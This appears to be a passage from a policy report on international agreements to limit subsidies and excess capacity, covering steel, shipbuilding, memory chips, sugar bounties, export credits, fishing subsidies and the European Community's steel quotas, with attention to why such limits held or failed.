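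By 2025 there were 395 active anti-dumping and anti-subsidy measures on steel from investigations begun since 2016. Eighteen countries opened 75 new investigations that year, 27 of them against China. Canada opened 20 and Brazil nine. The United States also doubled its general tariff on steel. In October 2025, Greer told the Forum that existing trade rules were inadequate and questioned other members' political will, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *USTR Calls on International Partners to Counter China’s Steel Overcapacity* (2025).

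A tariff can save mills in the country that imposes it, but it doesn't close surplus mills elsewhere. It may even increase world capacity, because higher prices make new domestic mills profitable. In Milwaukee, Greer credited the revival of American steelmaking to tariffs and "favorable tax treatment", among other things. The Berlin report lists tax reductions among the support that governments should avoid if it contributes to the surplus. It is debatable whether American tax breaks do, since many apply to all industries. Still, other countries have some reason to doubt that the United States wants to limit its own capacity.

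### How steel gets around the duties

The OECD studied what happened after its members opened investigations into Chinese steel in 2023 and 2024. It followed more than 260 cases, each covering one product and one importing country. Direct imports from China fell, as intended. But in 88 cases, Chinese exports of the same product to South-East Asia rose. In 51 of those, or about a fifth of all cases, South-East Asian exports of that product to OECD countries then rose too, completing the detour.

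These 51 cases are suspicious, but they don't prove evasion. South-East Asian mills might have exported more of their own steel once duties had removed their Chinese competitors, while Chinese steel replaced it in their home markets. This would be legal, though it would weaken the duties almost as much. The figure also misses a lot, because it covers only one region and only steel that arrives as the same product.

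A company can also avoid a duty by changing the steel on the way. If a duty applies to galvanised steel, which has a zinc coating, an exporter can ship uncoated sheet to another country and have it coated there. Rolling a sheet again can move it into a different customs category. Steel comes in about 3,500 grades, so there are many ways to change a product just enough to escape a duty. China's exports of semi-finished steel to South-East Asia quadrupled in 2025, and mills there may have used it to make products they sold to OECD countries.

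Steel can also enter a country inside other goods, such as containers, machinery and cars. Chinese steel that faced duties in one OECD country often went to another with weaker enforcement, which gave the second country a reason to impose duties of its own.

Tariffs on nearly all steel from nearly all countries are harder to evade than narrow duties, and the OECD considers them more effective. They also hit suppliers that have no surplus and don't subsidise.

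The Forum's members hope to do better by recording where steel was first melted and poured. This would expose Chinese steel that was only coated or relabelled in Vietnam. It wouldn't identify the steel in an imported car unless the importer had to trace every part, and steel from a Chinese-owned mill in Indonesia would correctly count as Indonesian. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam sent representatives to the Milwaukee meeting, which may help with enforcement. But these countries gain jobs and investment from the trade the Forum wants them to police.

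### China's reply

Chinese officials have long argued that the surplus is global, that it comes mainly from weak demand, and that China has done more than anyone to reduce it.

The claim that the steel surplus is global is partly right. China accounted for 54% of the world surplus in the third quarter of 2025. If that share held for the whole year, other countries had a surplus of about 290 million tonnes. China's share of the surplus is not much larger than its share of the world's capacity, which was about 45% in 2016. The Steel Committee itself accepted in November 2026 that governments could not solve the problem by targeting imports from a single country.

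The argument about weak demand was more convincing in 2016 than it is now. Weak demand explains part of the recent increase in the surplus, since China's demand for steel fell by an estimated 6.5% in 2025. But a slump should also discourage new building, and capacity has risen every year since 2022 even though world demand has fallen each year. China itself had accepted the Berlin report's judgement that the surplus was "no longer simply a cyclical issue".

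China claims to have cut the most steel capacity, and in tonnes it did, making over three-quarters of the gross cuts that members reported for 2014 to 2016. The European Union cut slightly more as a share of its capacity. China's large closures ended in 2018, and the present surplus has grown since then.

### Did sharing information fail?

Governments largely succeeded in measuring the problem by exchanging information. Within a year, 33 of them had provided or checked detailed figures on most of the world's steel capacity for the first time. The missing information was mostly what governments knew best and least wanted to reveal, such as lending by state banks.

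The data suffered less than one might expect when China stopped cooperating. The capacity chart in the Gqeberha statement is based on the OECD's own desk research, and the OECD can still estimate subsidies to Chinese firms and count new provincial programmes. It can do this because steel mills are large, local governments announce much of their support, and many companies publish accounts. The OECD also detected the detours through South-East Asia within about two years. According to USTR, the Forum now publishes a quarterly bulletin on capacity and trade.

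Better information didn't lead governments to subsidise less, because a lack of information had not been the obstacle to agreement. By 2017 they knew where the capacity was and roughly who was paying for it. USTR (2019) concluded that the Forum's recommendations and exchange of information "will not alone resolve the crisis", and later figures support that conclusion.

### Did restraint fail?

The voluntary promises to stop subsidising failed. The fifteen ministers who quoted the Hangzhou declaration in 2026, including India's, acknowledged that the surplus had grown worse despite it. China's subsidies rose fastest after it left the Forum. Much of the increase is therefore not evidence that China broke a promise while it was a member, but it does mean that the promise was easy to abandon.

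Governments never agreed to binding global restraint, so it has not had a fair test. No member of the Forum accepted a ceiling on its capacity, and under the Berlin principles no outside body could order a member to end a subsidy. The record is stronger evidence that large producers will refuse such limits than that the limits would fail if accepted.

China also had little to gain by accepting them. In the subsidy game between North and South, each country ends its subsidies because the other does the same. In steel, most other governments subsidised much less than China did, so they had little to give up in return. They could have offered access to their markets instead, but the United States imposed its tariff in 2018, while China was still a member and closing mills, so a Chinese official who wanted deeper cuts could not tell the provinces that foreign markets would open in return.

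## What happened in shipbuilding and semiconductors?

Governments went further in these two industries than they did in steel. In 1994 the main shipbuilding countries signed a binding ban on most subsidies, but it never took effect because the United States didn't ratify it. In 1986 the United States and Japan set minimum prices for memory chips, which took effect and helped South Korea become the leading producer. Since then governments have mostly promised to share information about chip subsidies, and there is little sign that these promises have stopped any of them from paying them.

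### What the shipbuilding agreement required

The shipbuilding agreement began with an American complaint. The United States had ended its construction subsidies in 1981, and its shipyards had since lost all their commercial orders for large ocean-going ships. In 1989 their association, the Shipbuilders Council of America, petitioned the government to act against subsidies in Germany, Japan, South Korea and Norway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OECD Shipbuilding Agreement and Legislation in the 105th Congress* (1998). The petition relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against foreign policies it considers unfair. The Council withdrew it that July in return for a promise of negotiations. Talks at the OECD began in October 1989 and took more than five years, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

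The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Norway signed the resulting agreement in December 1994. Together they built about four-fifths of the world's ships. They agreed to end grants, tax credits, cheap loan guarantees and most other support for building and repairing ships. They also agreed to tell one another about planned aid, ship prices, credit terms and the finances of their larger yards.

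Exceptions had caused the steel talks to fail two years earlier. The shipbuilding negotiators allowed a few and defined them narrowly. Belgium, Portugal and Spain could finish paying to restructure their yards, but the agreement fixed the amounts, purposes and deadlines. South Korea could also complete a restructuring programme. The United States kept its rule that ships carrying goods between American ports must be American-built, but other members could respond if its yards delivered too many such ships.

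The agreement also covered underpriced ships. Ordinary anti-dumping duties don't work well for ships, because a Greek owner can buy a ship in South Korea, register it in Liberia and never import it anywhere. The agreement instead let the buyer's country charge the shipyard. A yard that sold a ship for $10 million less than its fair value and harmed a competitor would have 180 days to pay the charge. If the buyer and the injured yard were in different member countries, the injured yard's government could ask the buyer's government to act.

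A member that suspected a breach could take the case to a panel. The panel's ruling was binding unless every member rejected it, so the losing country could not block it alone. The Global Forum on steel never had any of these powers.

### Why the United States didn't ratify

The agreement could take effect only after all the signatories had ratified it. This meant that no signatory would have to give up its subsidies while another kept paying them, but it also gave each one a veto. By 1998 only the United States had not ratified the agreement.

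The main opponents of the agreement were the six largest American shipyards. They had depended on navy orders during the 1980s, and when those declined they turned to commercial ships with the help of federal loan guarantees. Business Standard's *Us Close To Accord On Shipbuilding Subsidies* notes that Washington had revived the guarantee programme in 1994, the year it signed the agreement. The United States had no construction subsidies to lose when the talks began, but by the end its largest yards had loan guarantees they wanted to keep.

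The six yards left the Shipbuilders Council, whose petition had started the negotiations. They argued that foreign competitors would still receive restructuring aid, that the pricing rules would rarely help them because Americans bought few ships, and that China could go on subsidising because it hadn't signed. Medium-sized yards and shipping companies wanted the agreement because they expected other governments to outspend the American guarantees if it failed.

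The House of Representatives approved the agreement in 1996, but only after adding provisions its opponents wanted. Congress could add them because the fast-track procedure, which requires a vote without amendments, didn't apply. One proposal would have let American officials decide which ships were "military" and therefore exempt. Supporters replied that the agreement would fail if each country could decide this for itself. The other signatories were unwilling to renegotiate.

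According to the medium-sized yards, the other signatories had agreed to freeze their support while they waited for ratification. If so, the 1994 agreement, which the OECD still lists as not in force, restrained subsidies for a few years. The Congressional Research Service found that by 1998 signatories had begun to subsidise again. The European Union stopped aid for new shipbuilding contracts at the end of 2000 under its own rules, then allowed some of it again in 2002 in response to South Korean competition.

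### Later talks, with and without China

The second attempt at a shipbuilding agreement included China. The OECD invited non-members to negotiate on an equal footing from 2002, and Brazil, China, Romania and others accepted. The 26 governments in the talks accounted for 96% of world shipbuilding, according to The Motorship's *OECD halts negotiations on shipbuilding agreement*. They paused the talks in 2005, officially to look for ways forward and build more support within the industry, according to Marine Link.

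The talks never resumed, and the OECD ended them in December 2010 because the participants could not agree on how to treat prices, according to *OECD has decided to terminate negotiations on a Shipbuilding Agreement* (2010). The same dispute had caused the pause five years earlier, and China's participation had not been enough to resolve it.

Pricing rules are hard to agree on because a shipyard may charge low prices for several reasons. It may receive a subsidy, pay low wages, or accept a small loss to keep a dock from sitting empty. A rule strict enough to catch hidden subsidies would also catch some unsubsidized yards. Countries with low-cost yards have reason to fear such a rule, while their competitors may think a subsidy ban is too easy to evade without one.

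The European Union was left with little influence. According to minutes of a European Commission (2010) meeting with the industry that month, the subsidy chapter of the EU's trade agreement with South Korea was effectively its only remaining instrument. In 2012 the International Chamber of Shipping, the main association of shipowners, called for new negotiations, according to Cruise Industry News' *ICS Calls For Resumption of OECD Shipbuilding Talks* (2012). Shipowners benefit from cheap ships, but too many ships lower the freight rates they can charge.

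A third attempt failed shortly before 2020. Members of the OECD's shipbuilding group, which doesn't include China, had tried to agree on binding rules on subsidies and prices. TradeWinds reported that Japan's transport ministry blamed the collapse on South Korea's refusal to accept rules on either. According to Lloyd's List's *South Korea frustrates OECD’s efforts in new shipbuilding competition regime*, the group then agreed to a Japanese proposal that included an analysis of costs.

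### How China became the largest shipbuilder

In the mid-1990s Japan built roughly 40% of the world's ship tonnage, South Korea about 25% and China around 5%. By 2023 China built slightly more than 50%, South Korea more than 25%, Japan about 15% and the United States around 0.1%.

Subsidies explain part of this change. *China's Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2019) estimated that government support from 2006 to 2013 raised China's share of the world market by more than 40%. About 70% of the gain came from taking business from shipyards in other countries. Support also left the industry with more small yards and more idle capacity. China's lower wages and growing trade would have helped its yards even without the subsidies.

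If the 1994 agreement had taken effect, it would probably have come under strain as China's shipbuilding industry grew. The signatories could not have matched Chinese subsidies without breaking its rules, and the charge on underpriced ships applied only to yards in member countries. They would have had to persuade China to join, lose business or leave the agreement.

After orders collapsed in the 1970s, Japan's government made shipbuilders scrap more than a third of their capacity, and it made them cut again in the late 1980s. The cuts reduced Japan's losses but also made room for South Korea, which was building some of the world's largest shipyards during the same period and overtook Japan around 2000.

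### The American port fees

The United States next tried to act alone against Chinese shipbuilding. After labour unions petitioned for action in March 2024, investigators concluded that China had used unfair practices to dominate the industry. Tariffs would have had little effect because the United States imports few Chinese-built ships. But Section 301 also allows action against services (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the government could charge ships for using American ports.

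The fees took effect on 14 October 2025. They were as high as $50 per net ton per voyage, according to FreightWaves' *US suspends port fees on Chinese ships* (2025). At that rate, a ship of 50,000 net tons would owe $2.5 million per voyage. Marine Link (2025) put the expected cost at $3.2 billion a year for large Chinese-built vessels. China responded with fees on American-linked ships.

Both countries suspended their fees on 10 November, after less than a month, as part of a wider trade truce. USTR (2025) based its decision on China's commitment to negotiate over the issues in the investigation. The United States has extended its suspension until 9 January 2027, according to Schuler's *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of special port fees on U.S. ships* (2026) reports that China has extended the suspension of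 both its fees and its investigation into threats to its shipping and shipbuilding supply chains until 10 January 2027.

The fees were in force too briefly to show whether they could have reduced Chinese capacity. Even permanent fees might have achieved little, since a shipping company with a mixed fleet can use its Korean-built ships on American routes and its Chinese-built ships elsewhere. The fees were mainly useful for bargaining, and Washington gave them up before China had agreed to close any shipyards.

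### Minimum prices for memory chips

The closest precedent to an agreement on compute comes from the chip industry. In 1985 the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, collapsed. Japanese companies had invested heavily and were taking over the market. Intel and most other American producers stopped making DRAM. American companies asked their government for anti-dumping duties and better access to Japanese customers.

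Instead of imposing the duties, the United States reached an arrangement with Japan in 1986. It had three parts:

- **Minimum prices:** The US Commerce Department calculated a price for each Japanese producer from that company's own costs plus a profit margin. The company could not sell below it in the United States.
- **Exports to other countries:** The Japanese government promised to monitor these prices too. Otherwise cheap chips could have reached American customers through Hong Kong or Singapore, or given foreign computer makers an advantage over American ones.
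- **A market-share target:** In a side letter, Japan acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have at least 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years, about twice their share at the time.

The US government soon decided that Japan wasn't complying. In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. He exempted chips because American computer makers needed them. Later that year he lifted the tariffs that punished Japan for selling chips at low prices in other countries, but those concerning access to the Japanese market stayed until the two governments renewed the arrangement in 1991. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20% at the end of 1992, more than a year late.

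### What happened to prices and output

Japan's trade ministry told chip companies to reduce their DRAM output in early 1987. This is the clearest case in either industry of an international arrangement leading to lower production. It worked because a few Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM and their government could put pressure on all of them.

Memory prices normally fall steeply from year to year. After the arrangement they stopped falling, and in 1988 they rose as computer makers ran short of chips. The shortage arose partly because demand for computers had recovered and producers were having trouble switching to a new generation of memory, but the minimum prices and lower output made it worse. Japanese producers made large profits, partly at the expense of the American computer makers who were their customers.

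The European Community complained that the two countries were raising prices for everyone else. In 1988 a panel of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, found that Japan's control of prices on exports to other countries broke the rules against export restrictions. In the subsidy game, exporting countries that restrict output together also harm buyers by raising prices.

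The arrangement did help some American producers. Micron and Texas Instruments, which had stayed in DRAM, received higher prices for their chips, and Micron is still a major memory producer. Most American companies that had left the business stayed out. Several chip and computer companies planned a joint DRAM factory in 1989 but failed to raise enough money.

### How restraint helped South Korea

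Samsung had entered the DRAM business in 1983 and lost money during the slump. It kept investing and was ready to sell when prices recovered. The arrangement put no limits on Korean companies. By the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer.

The model of North and South shows how this can happen. If the two governments agree to limit their firms to 3 units each instead of 4, each country's income rises from 16 to 18. Now suppose a firm in a third country, East, has the same cost per unit as the others and is considering building a plant that would cost 6 per period.

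If North and South are making 4 units each, East's best output is 2 units. That lowers the margin to 2, so East would earn 4, less than its plant costs, and it stays out. If North and South have agreed to make 3 units each, East's best output is 3 units at a margin of 3. It would earn 9, enough to cover the cost of its plant, so it enters. North and South then earn 9 each, instead of the 16 they earned before the agreement.

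Samsung might have succeeded without the arrangement. It had bought technology from Micron, it had a rich parent company, and a sharp rise in the yen was making Japanese chips more expensive. Still, the high prices of 1988 came when Samsung needed money for its next factories. By 1992 Micron was asking the US government for anti-dumping duties on Korean memory chips.

Korean support also kept chip capacity open. In 2001, during another slump, state-controlled banks helped to rescue the memory producer Hynix. The United States imposed duties of about 44% on its chips in 2003, and the European Union about 35%. Hynix survived, partly because it could supply American customers from a factory in Oregon. Rival companies considered its capacity surplus in 2001, but the company, now called SK Hynix, has since helped to relieve a shortage and is a leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory that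 AI chips need.

### Yearly meetings on chips

The United States and Japan ended the market-share target in 1996 and replaced the arrangement with a forum. Companies from the main chip-producing countries formed the World Semiconductor Council, and since 1999 their governments have had to meet at least once a year to discuss its recommendations. According to USTR, an industry association could join the council only if its government had abolished tariffs on chips or promised to do so quickly. The members now include China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

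The forum has helped to lower tariffs. In 2006, for example, several members dropped tariffs on chips that combine more than one circuit in a package. This was easy to agree on because nearly all chip companies benefit from free trade in chips.

The governments disagreed about subsidies. In 2017 they endorsed guidelines under which support for the chip industry should be transparent, respect market forces and not discriminate against foreign companies. The guidelines were voluntary and did not limit the amount of support. China launched a second national chip fund in 2019 and a third, larger one in 2024. The United States passed the CHIPS Act in 2022. No government is known to have cancelled a programme because of the guidelines.

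### Measuring hidden support

In a 2019 study, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, the OECD estimated that governments gave 21 large chip companies more than $50 billion in support from 2014 to 2018. Besides grants and tax breaks, the OECD counted below-market loans and equity, which governments rarely report as subsidies.

Equity is cheap when a state shareholder accepts a lower return than a private investor would. Suppose a state fund invests $2 billion in a chip company and earns 2% a year, when private investors would expect 10% from a company with similar risks. The fund is giving up $160 million a year, although no payment to the company appears in any budget. Nearly all the equity support in the study went to Chinese companies, and the OECD found what looked like a direct link between the state funds' investments and new chip factories.

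Such estimates depend on what return a private investor would expect, and some investments earn low returns for reasons unrelated to policy. But the OECD could make these estimates from company accounts, without relying on governments, which had not told the steel forum about cheap loans from state banks. The study gave China's competitors better evidence for their complaints, though Chinese support for chips continued to grow.

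### The promise to avoid a subsidy race

The United States and the European Union made a more specific promise in 2022, when they agreed through their Trade and Technology Council, a regular meeting of ministers, to avoid a subsidy race. Both were planning large chip subsidies, and officials feared that companies would play them off against each other. That December they set up one system for telling each other about public support for chip projects and another for warning of shortages.

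Sharing this information could save money. A company that wants to build in Germany can say that Ohio has offered it $3 billion more, but it can't exaggerate the offer if German officials can check it. If the offer is real, though, the officials only learn how much they have to pay to match it.

Intel's case shows how little the promise restrained subsidies. Germany had offered the company €6.8 billion for a factory in Magdeburg. In June 2023, six months after the information system began, it raised the offer to €9.9 billion because Intel said its costs had risen. Intel cancelled the factory in 2025 because it was losing money and short of customers.

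The two sides extended the information system for three years in April 2024. The OECD had created an informal network in 2023 for governments to exchange information on chip supply and policy. One of its first products was a common classification of chips and factories, which governments need before they can add up their capacity. A wafer may carry anything from simple washing machine controllers to AI processors, and a factory that makes the controllers usually can't make the processors. The network has no power to limit subsidies or capacity.

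### Is there a surplus of older chips?

The current dispute over excess chip capacity is about older types of chip, which American officials call foundational semiconductors. These have larger circuits than AI chips and control things such as car brakes, chargers and factory machines. China has invested heavily in factories for them, partly because American export controls make it hard to buy the equipment for making more advanced chips. In late 2023, forecasters expected China to have at least a third of the world's capacity for older chips by 2027.

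The fifteen trade ministers who met in Milwaukee in October 2026 included these chips among five sectors of concern. But their statement, published by USTR, refers to "existing or future projected" excess capacity and gives no figures for any sector. They promised to set up a group for each sector, share non-confidential data and explore joint action, but they set no limits. Neither China nor Taiwan, the home of TSMC, had a minister among the fifteen.

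The evidence of a current surplus is weaker for chips than for steel. In late 2025, a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, interrupted the supply of simple chips, and carmakers such as Honda had to cut production. The world may have had enough chip factories, but a carmaker can't quickly replace one approved chip with another.

### Do the American tariffs cover chips?

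The United States already charges a 50% tariff on Chinese chips because of an earlier dispute over technology. In December 2025 it added a 0% tariff on older Chinese chips. EY (2025) reports that the rate will rise on 23 June 2027 and thinks Washington designed the delay to protect its truce with China. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* notes that officials must announce the new rate by 24 May but could still change the timetable.

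In March 2026 the United States opened a much broader investigation into excess capacity in 16 economies. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026) lists semiconductors and ships among the affected sectors, but this opening notice contains little evidence on chips. For Singapore, USTR cites a trade surplus led by chips and other goods, and expects the surplus in the chip supply chain to grow. A trade surplus doesn't show that factories are idle or subsidised. Singapore could export more chips than it imports simply because it is good at making them.

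USTR also treats a utilisation rate of about 80% as healthy for many industries. Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026) traces this figure to research on steel. By USTR's own numbers, American factories as a whole have not reached 80% in the past fifteen years. Their rate was 75.2% in November 2024, and China's was 74.4% in 2025. In its notice, USTR presents China's low rate as evidence of excess capacity, but the low American rate as evidence of harm from foreign competition.

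On 25 November USTR ruled against 14 of the economies and proposed tariffs on them. The rate for China would be 20%, or 40% if the truce collapses, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). A Chinese spokesman called overcapacity "a false issue". The ruling on South Korea lists semiconductors among the sectors where the country's policies increase risks to American economic security, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026).

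The ruling on Japan is more detailed about chips, and criticises about ¥2.9 trillion in promised support for Rapidus, a new company that plans to make advanced chips, and more than ¥1.2 trillion for TSMC's Japanese subsidiary. But the proposed tariff of up to 15% on Japanese goods exempts chips, because a separate national security tariff already covers them, according to 日本時事新聞's *米USTR、日本製品に最大15％の関税案 通商法301条で「過剰生産」と判定* (2026). The new tariff would therefore fall on Japan's other goods, and ending its chip subsidies would not directly lower the duty on its chips. The United States is also subsidising its own new chip factories, which makes it harder to persuade Japan to stop.

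*USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026) argues that the proposed tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve the overcapacity problem. The tariffs also complicate cooperation, because eight of the 14 ministers who joined the United States in the Milwaukee statement represent the European Union, its member states or other economies that now face them.

### Outsiders and insiders

The steel case showed that large producers may refuse to accept limits. Memory chips show that even a limit they accept can fail if another country can expand production. The United States and Japan controlled most of the DRAM market in 1986, but Samsung needed only a few years to build new factories. An outsider's importance therefore depends on how quickly it can enter the market as well as how much it produces when the agreement begins.

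Shipbuilding supports this conclusion less strongly. China was still a small producer when American shipyards cited it in arguing against the 1994 agreement. The US was part of that agreement, and its own Congress kept the agreement from taking effect. Later talks failed with China present, then failed again without it. A government's own companies can also push it out of an agreement, especially if they start to receive a subsidy during the talks.

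In both industries, governments were more willing to share information than to accept limits. South Korea blocked rules on ship subsidies and prices, but the OECD group could still agree to study costs. Chip producers accepted guidelines, notifications and a common classification, none of which required them to close a factory. A government gives up little by sharing data, and it can use what it learns to match a rival's subsidy as easily as to negotiate an end to it.

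USTR is now asking for comments on whether to negotiate a multi-country agreement on excess capacity. For older chips, an agreement without China would leave out the producer whose expansion worries the others most. If the members closed factories or cut subsidies, Chinese companies could take their customers. If they only kept out Chinese chips, they would have a reason to build more factories of their own.

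## When have states held each other to limits?

Governments have kept to mutual limits for years at a time in several fields. European states stopped paying bounties on sugar for about a decade before the First World War. The main naval powers scrapped battleships in the 1920s and built very few new ones until the mid-1930s. The European Community cut its steel capacity by 15% in four years. Five factors help to explain why these limits held when the promises of the Global Forum on steel did not: how many parties there were, what they counted, who checked, the consequences of a breach, and who paid for the loss.

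### Sugar

In the late nineteenth century, governments in continental Europe paid their beet-sugar producers bounties on exports. The payments became a heavy burden, but any country that stopped alone would have lost exports to the others. Agreements in 1864 and 1877 failed, largely because neither contained a penalty. Nine governments tried again in Brussels in March 1902.

Many of the bounties were hidden in the tax system. Suppose a government taxed beet on the assumption that a tonne yields 100 kilograms of sugar, and refunded the tax on exported sugar. A factory that got 120 kilograms from a tonne and exported it all would pay tax on 100 and receive a refund on 120. The *International Convention Relative to Bounties on Sugar* (UK Treaty Series, 1903) therefore banned "profits derived from excess of yield" as well as open payments. It also required each government to keep revenue officers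 in its sugar factories day and night, with the right to enter every part of the building. Once officers recorded a factory's actual output, its owner could no longer claim refunds on untaxed sugar. Because each government used its own officers, governments still had to trust one another's officials.

High tariffs could have the same effect as a bounty, because producers who charged high prices in a protected home market could afford to sell cheaply abroad. The convention limited the surtax, the extra tax on foreign sugar, to 6 francs per 100 kilograms of refined sugar, and treated half of any excess as a bounty. A country with a surtax of 20 francs would be 14 francs over the limit, so its sugar would face a duty of at least 7 francs in every member country.

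A permanent commission in Brussels decided which countries outside the agreement were paying bounties and how large they were. It voted by majority, and members had to impose the matching duties within two months. A government could appeal only to the same commission, which had a month to give its final answer. Its powers over members' own bounties were weaker. It could report on them, and any member could then ask for a conference. Even so, France, Austria and Hungary changed their sugar laws after its first session.

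Britain's membership made the penalty effective. Britain was the world's largest sugar market, according to Fakhri (2014) in *The institutionalisation of free trade and empire*. Peru, which joined in 1904, and Argentina, which never joined, changed their taxes and duties to keep access to the British and European markets. The convention also helped governments resist their own sugar producers. By Fakhri's account, Germany's delegate explained that his government needed leverage against a politically powerful industry. It could now tell producers that they would lose the bounty but would no longer have to compete with subsidised foreign sugar in Britain.

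Britain had joined the convention mainly to help its West Indian colonies, where subsidised beet sugar was ruining cane growers. It gave the growers £250,000 to keep them going until the convention took effect. The growers gained less than they had hoped, because most of the sugar the British ate was still refined beet sugar from Europe, and the convention stopped Britain from subsidising cane growers.

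British buyers paid higher prices for sugar under the agreement. A 1907 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past quotes a London journal that summed up the result as "dearer sugar", and reports that confectioners employed more than 100,000 people. Russia had also put retaliatory duties on tea from British India and Ceylon. In 1907 the other members released Britain from the obligation to penalise subsidised sugar, because Britain would otherwise have left.

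Russia joined later that year on unusual terms. It could keep its bounties but had to limit its exports to 200,000 tons a year after the first year. When the European beet crop failed in 1911, Russia had 500,000 tons to spare, and Britain wanted it. The continental producers allowed Russia an extra 150,000 tons that season and 50,000 in each of the next two. Britain thought this too little and withdrew in September 1913.

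Fakhri dates the effective end of the convention to Britain's departure. The continental members had renewed it until 1918, but the outbreak of war in 1914 undid their agreements, according to *Pioneering multilateralism*, a history of the sugar negotiations. The war therefore makes it impossible to know whether the bounties would have returned without the British market to deter them.

### Export credits

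Governments also compete by lending to foreign customers. If an airline in Kenya is choosing between American and European aircraft, a cheap government loan can decide the sale. In 1978 the European Community and 11 other countries agreed on minimum terms for such loans. The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) traces how they tightened the rules. They raised minimum interest rates in 1983 and later tied them to market rates. In 1997 they agreed on minimum fees for the risk that a borrower will not repay.

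A government can disguise a cheap export loan as foreign aid by requiring the recipient to spend it on the donor's goods. The participants made this more expensive by raising the minimum share of such aid that had to be a gift from 20% to 25% in 1985 and 35% in 1987. A donor that wanted to win a $100 million contract this way then had to give away at least $35 million, up from $20 million. In 1991 the participants also banned this kind of aid for richer developing countries and for projects that banks would finance.

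The OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2023) has no court and no fines. Its main sanction is that other participants may match an offer that undercuts the agreed terms. Suppose the minimum interest rate is 6% and France lends a buyer $100 million at 3%, giving up $3 million in the first year. If Japan then offers 3% too, France has given up the interest without gaining an advantage. The agreement contains procedures for matching and for notifying the other participants in advance. In the subsidy game between North and South, a cheat gained until the other side found out. Advance notice can reduce that period to almost nothing, because a rival can respond before the buyer signs.

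Governments have another reason to comply. Loans that follow the rules have a "safe haven" under WTO subsidy law, according to the OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings*. A government that lends on easier terms loses this protection and may have to defend itself in a trade dispute.

OECD members first adopted limits on ship loans in 1969, before the main agreement. A later version is still in force, but the much broader shipbuilding agreement of 1994 never took effect. An interest rate is easier to define than a fair price for a ship. The loan limits also left governments free to help their shipyards in other ways, which made the limits easier to accept but less useful against surplus yards.

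The arrangement has survived for 48 years, but the absence of China and India, both major lenders, has undermined it, according to the trade magazine GTR's *OECD Arrangement participants fail to clinch modernisation deals*. In July 2023 the participants raised the maximum loan term to 15 years, from 8.5 years for rich countries and 10 for others. Loans for nuclear and climate projects can now run for 22 years instead of 18. Atkins's *Coming to an Arrangement* discusses these changes in the context of competition from China and India. The participants were partly acting as a group to match those competitors. They still have common limits, but outsiders' behaviour now affects how strict those limits can be.

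Some outsiders have joined the arrangement, with South Korea becoming a full participant in 1997 and Türkiye in 2018. Brazil, home of the aircraft maker Embraer, joined only the rules on aircraft loans, in 2007. Few countries make airliners, so adding Brazil brought the main lenders together.

### Fishing fleets

The WTO's fisheries agreement is the newest of these limits and has by far the most parties. Governments began negotiating in 2001, adopted the agreement in 2022 and brought it into force on 15 September 2025, after 111 members had ratified it. It prohibits three kinds of subsidy, according to the World Resources Institute's *WTO Agreement to Tackle Harmful Fisheries Enters into Force* (2025):

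- support for illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing
- support for fishing overfished stocks, unless the government is taking measures to rebuild them
- support for fishing on parts of the high seas that no organisation regulates

Most subsidies that enlarge fishing fleets are still legal. A government can pay for a new trawler or its fuel if the boat fishes lawfully and the stock is not officially overfished. Atieno, in *WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies Enters into Force*, cites an estimate that governments spend $22 billion a year on subsidies that expand fishing capacity. These payments do harm even when every boat fishes lawfully, because the fleet as a whole becomes too large for the fish available.

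Governments postponed the rules on capacity because they could not agree on who should have to stop subsidising it. India and other developing countries wanted long exemptions to build up their own fishing fleets. They also objected to a draft that would have let the largest subsidisers continue if they showed that they managed their fish stocks well. According to the IISD, a Canadian research institute, the United Nations had set 2020 as the deadline for banning subsidies that add to overcapacity. The narrower agreement took effect in 2025, still without capacity rules. If WTO members don't adopt those rules by September 2029, the whole agreement will lapse unless they decide to keep it.

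The existing bans also depend heavily on governments' own judgements. A coastal state decides whether a stock in its waters is overfished, so a government that wants to keep paying subsidies has a reason not to find overfishing. Other members can ask questions in a WTO committee or start a dispute, which can take years to resolve. WeAreAquaculture's *First global treaty to curb harmful fishing subsidies enters into force* reports that 17 members had pledged more than $18 million to a fund that helps poorer members with the cost of complying. That is less than a thousandth of what governments spend each year on expanding their fleets.

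### Europe's steel quotas

The European Community first tried to deal with its steel surplus through voluntary limits. From January 1977, companies promised the European Commission, the Community's executive, that they would keep their deliveries to levels it suggested every quarter. In 1978 the Commission added minimum prices and agreements with foreign suppliers to restrain imports. These measures did little to reduce capacity, which rose from 201 million tonnes in 1977 to 203 million in 1980, according to *The Steel Crisis in the United States and the European Community* (Tarr 1988). The voluntary agreement on output collapsed in 1980.

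On 31 October 1980 the Commission declared a "manifest crisis", which allowed it to make the limits compulsory. It set quarterly production targets for each type of steel and gave each company a share, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990). From the end of 1982, companies had to declare their deliveries country by country, and a year later they also needed a production certificate for each delivery. The Commission could fine a company up to the value of the steel it produced above its quota.

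Governments had given the Commission these powers in the treaty that set up the European Coal and Steel Community in the early 1950s. In 1980 they still had to approve the use of those powers, but they didn't have to design an enforcement system and get it through nine parliaments while their mills were losing money.

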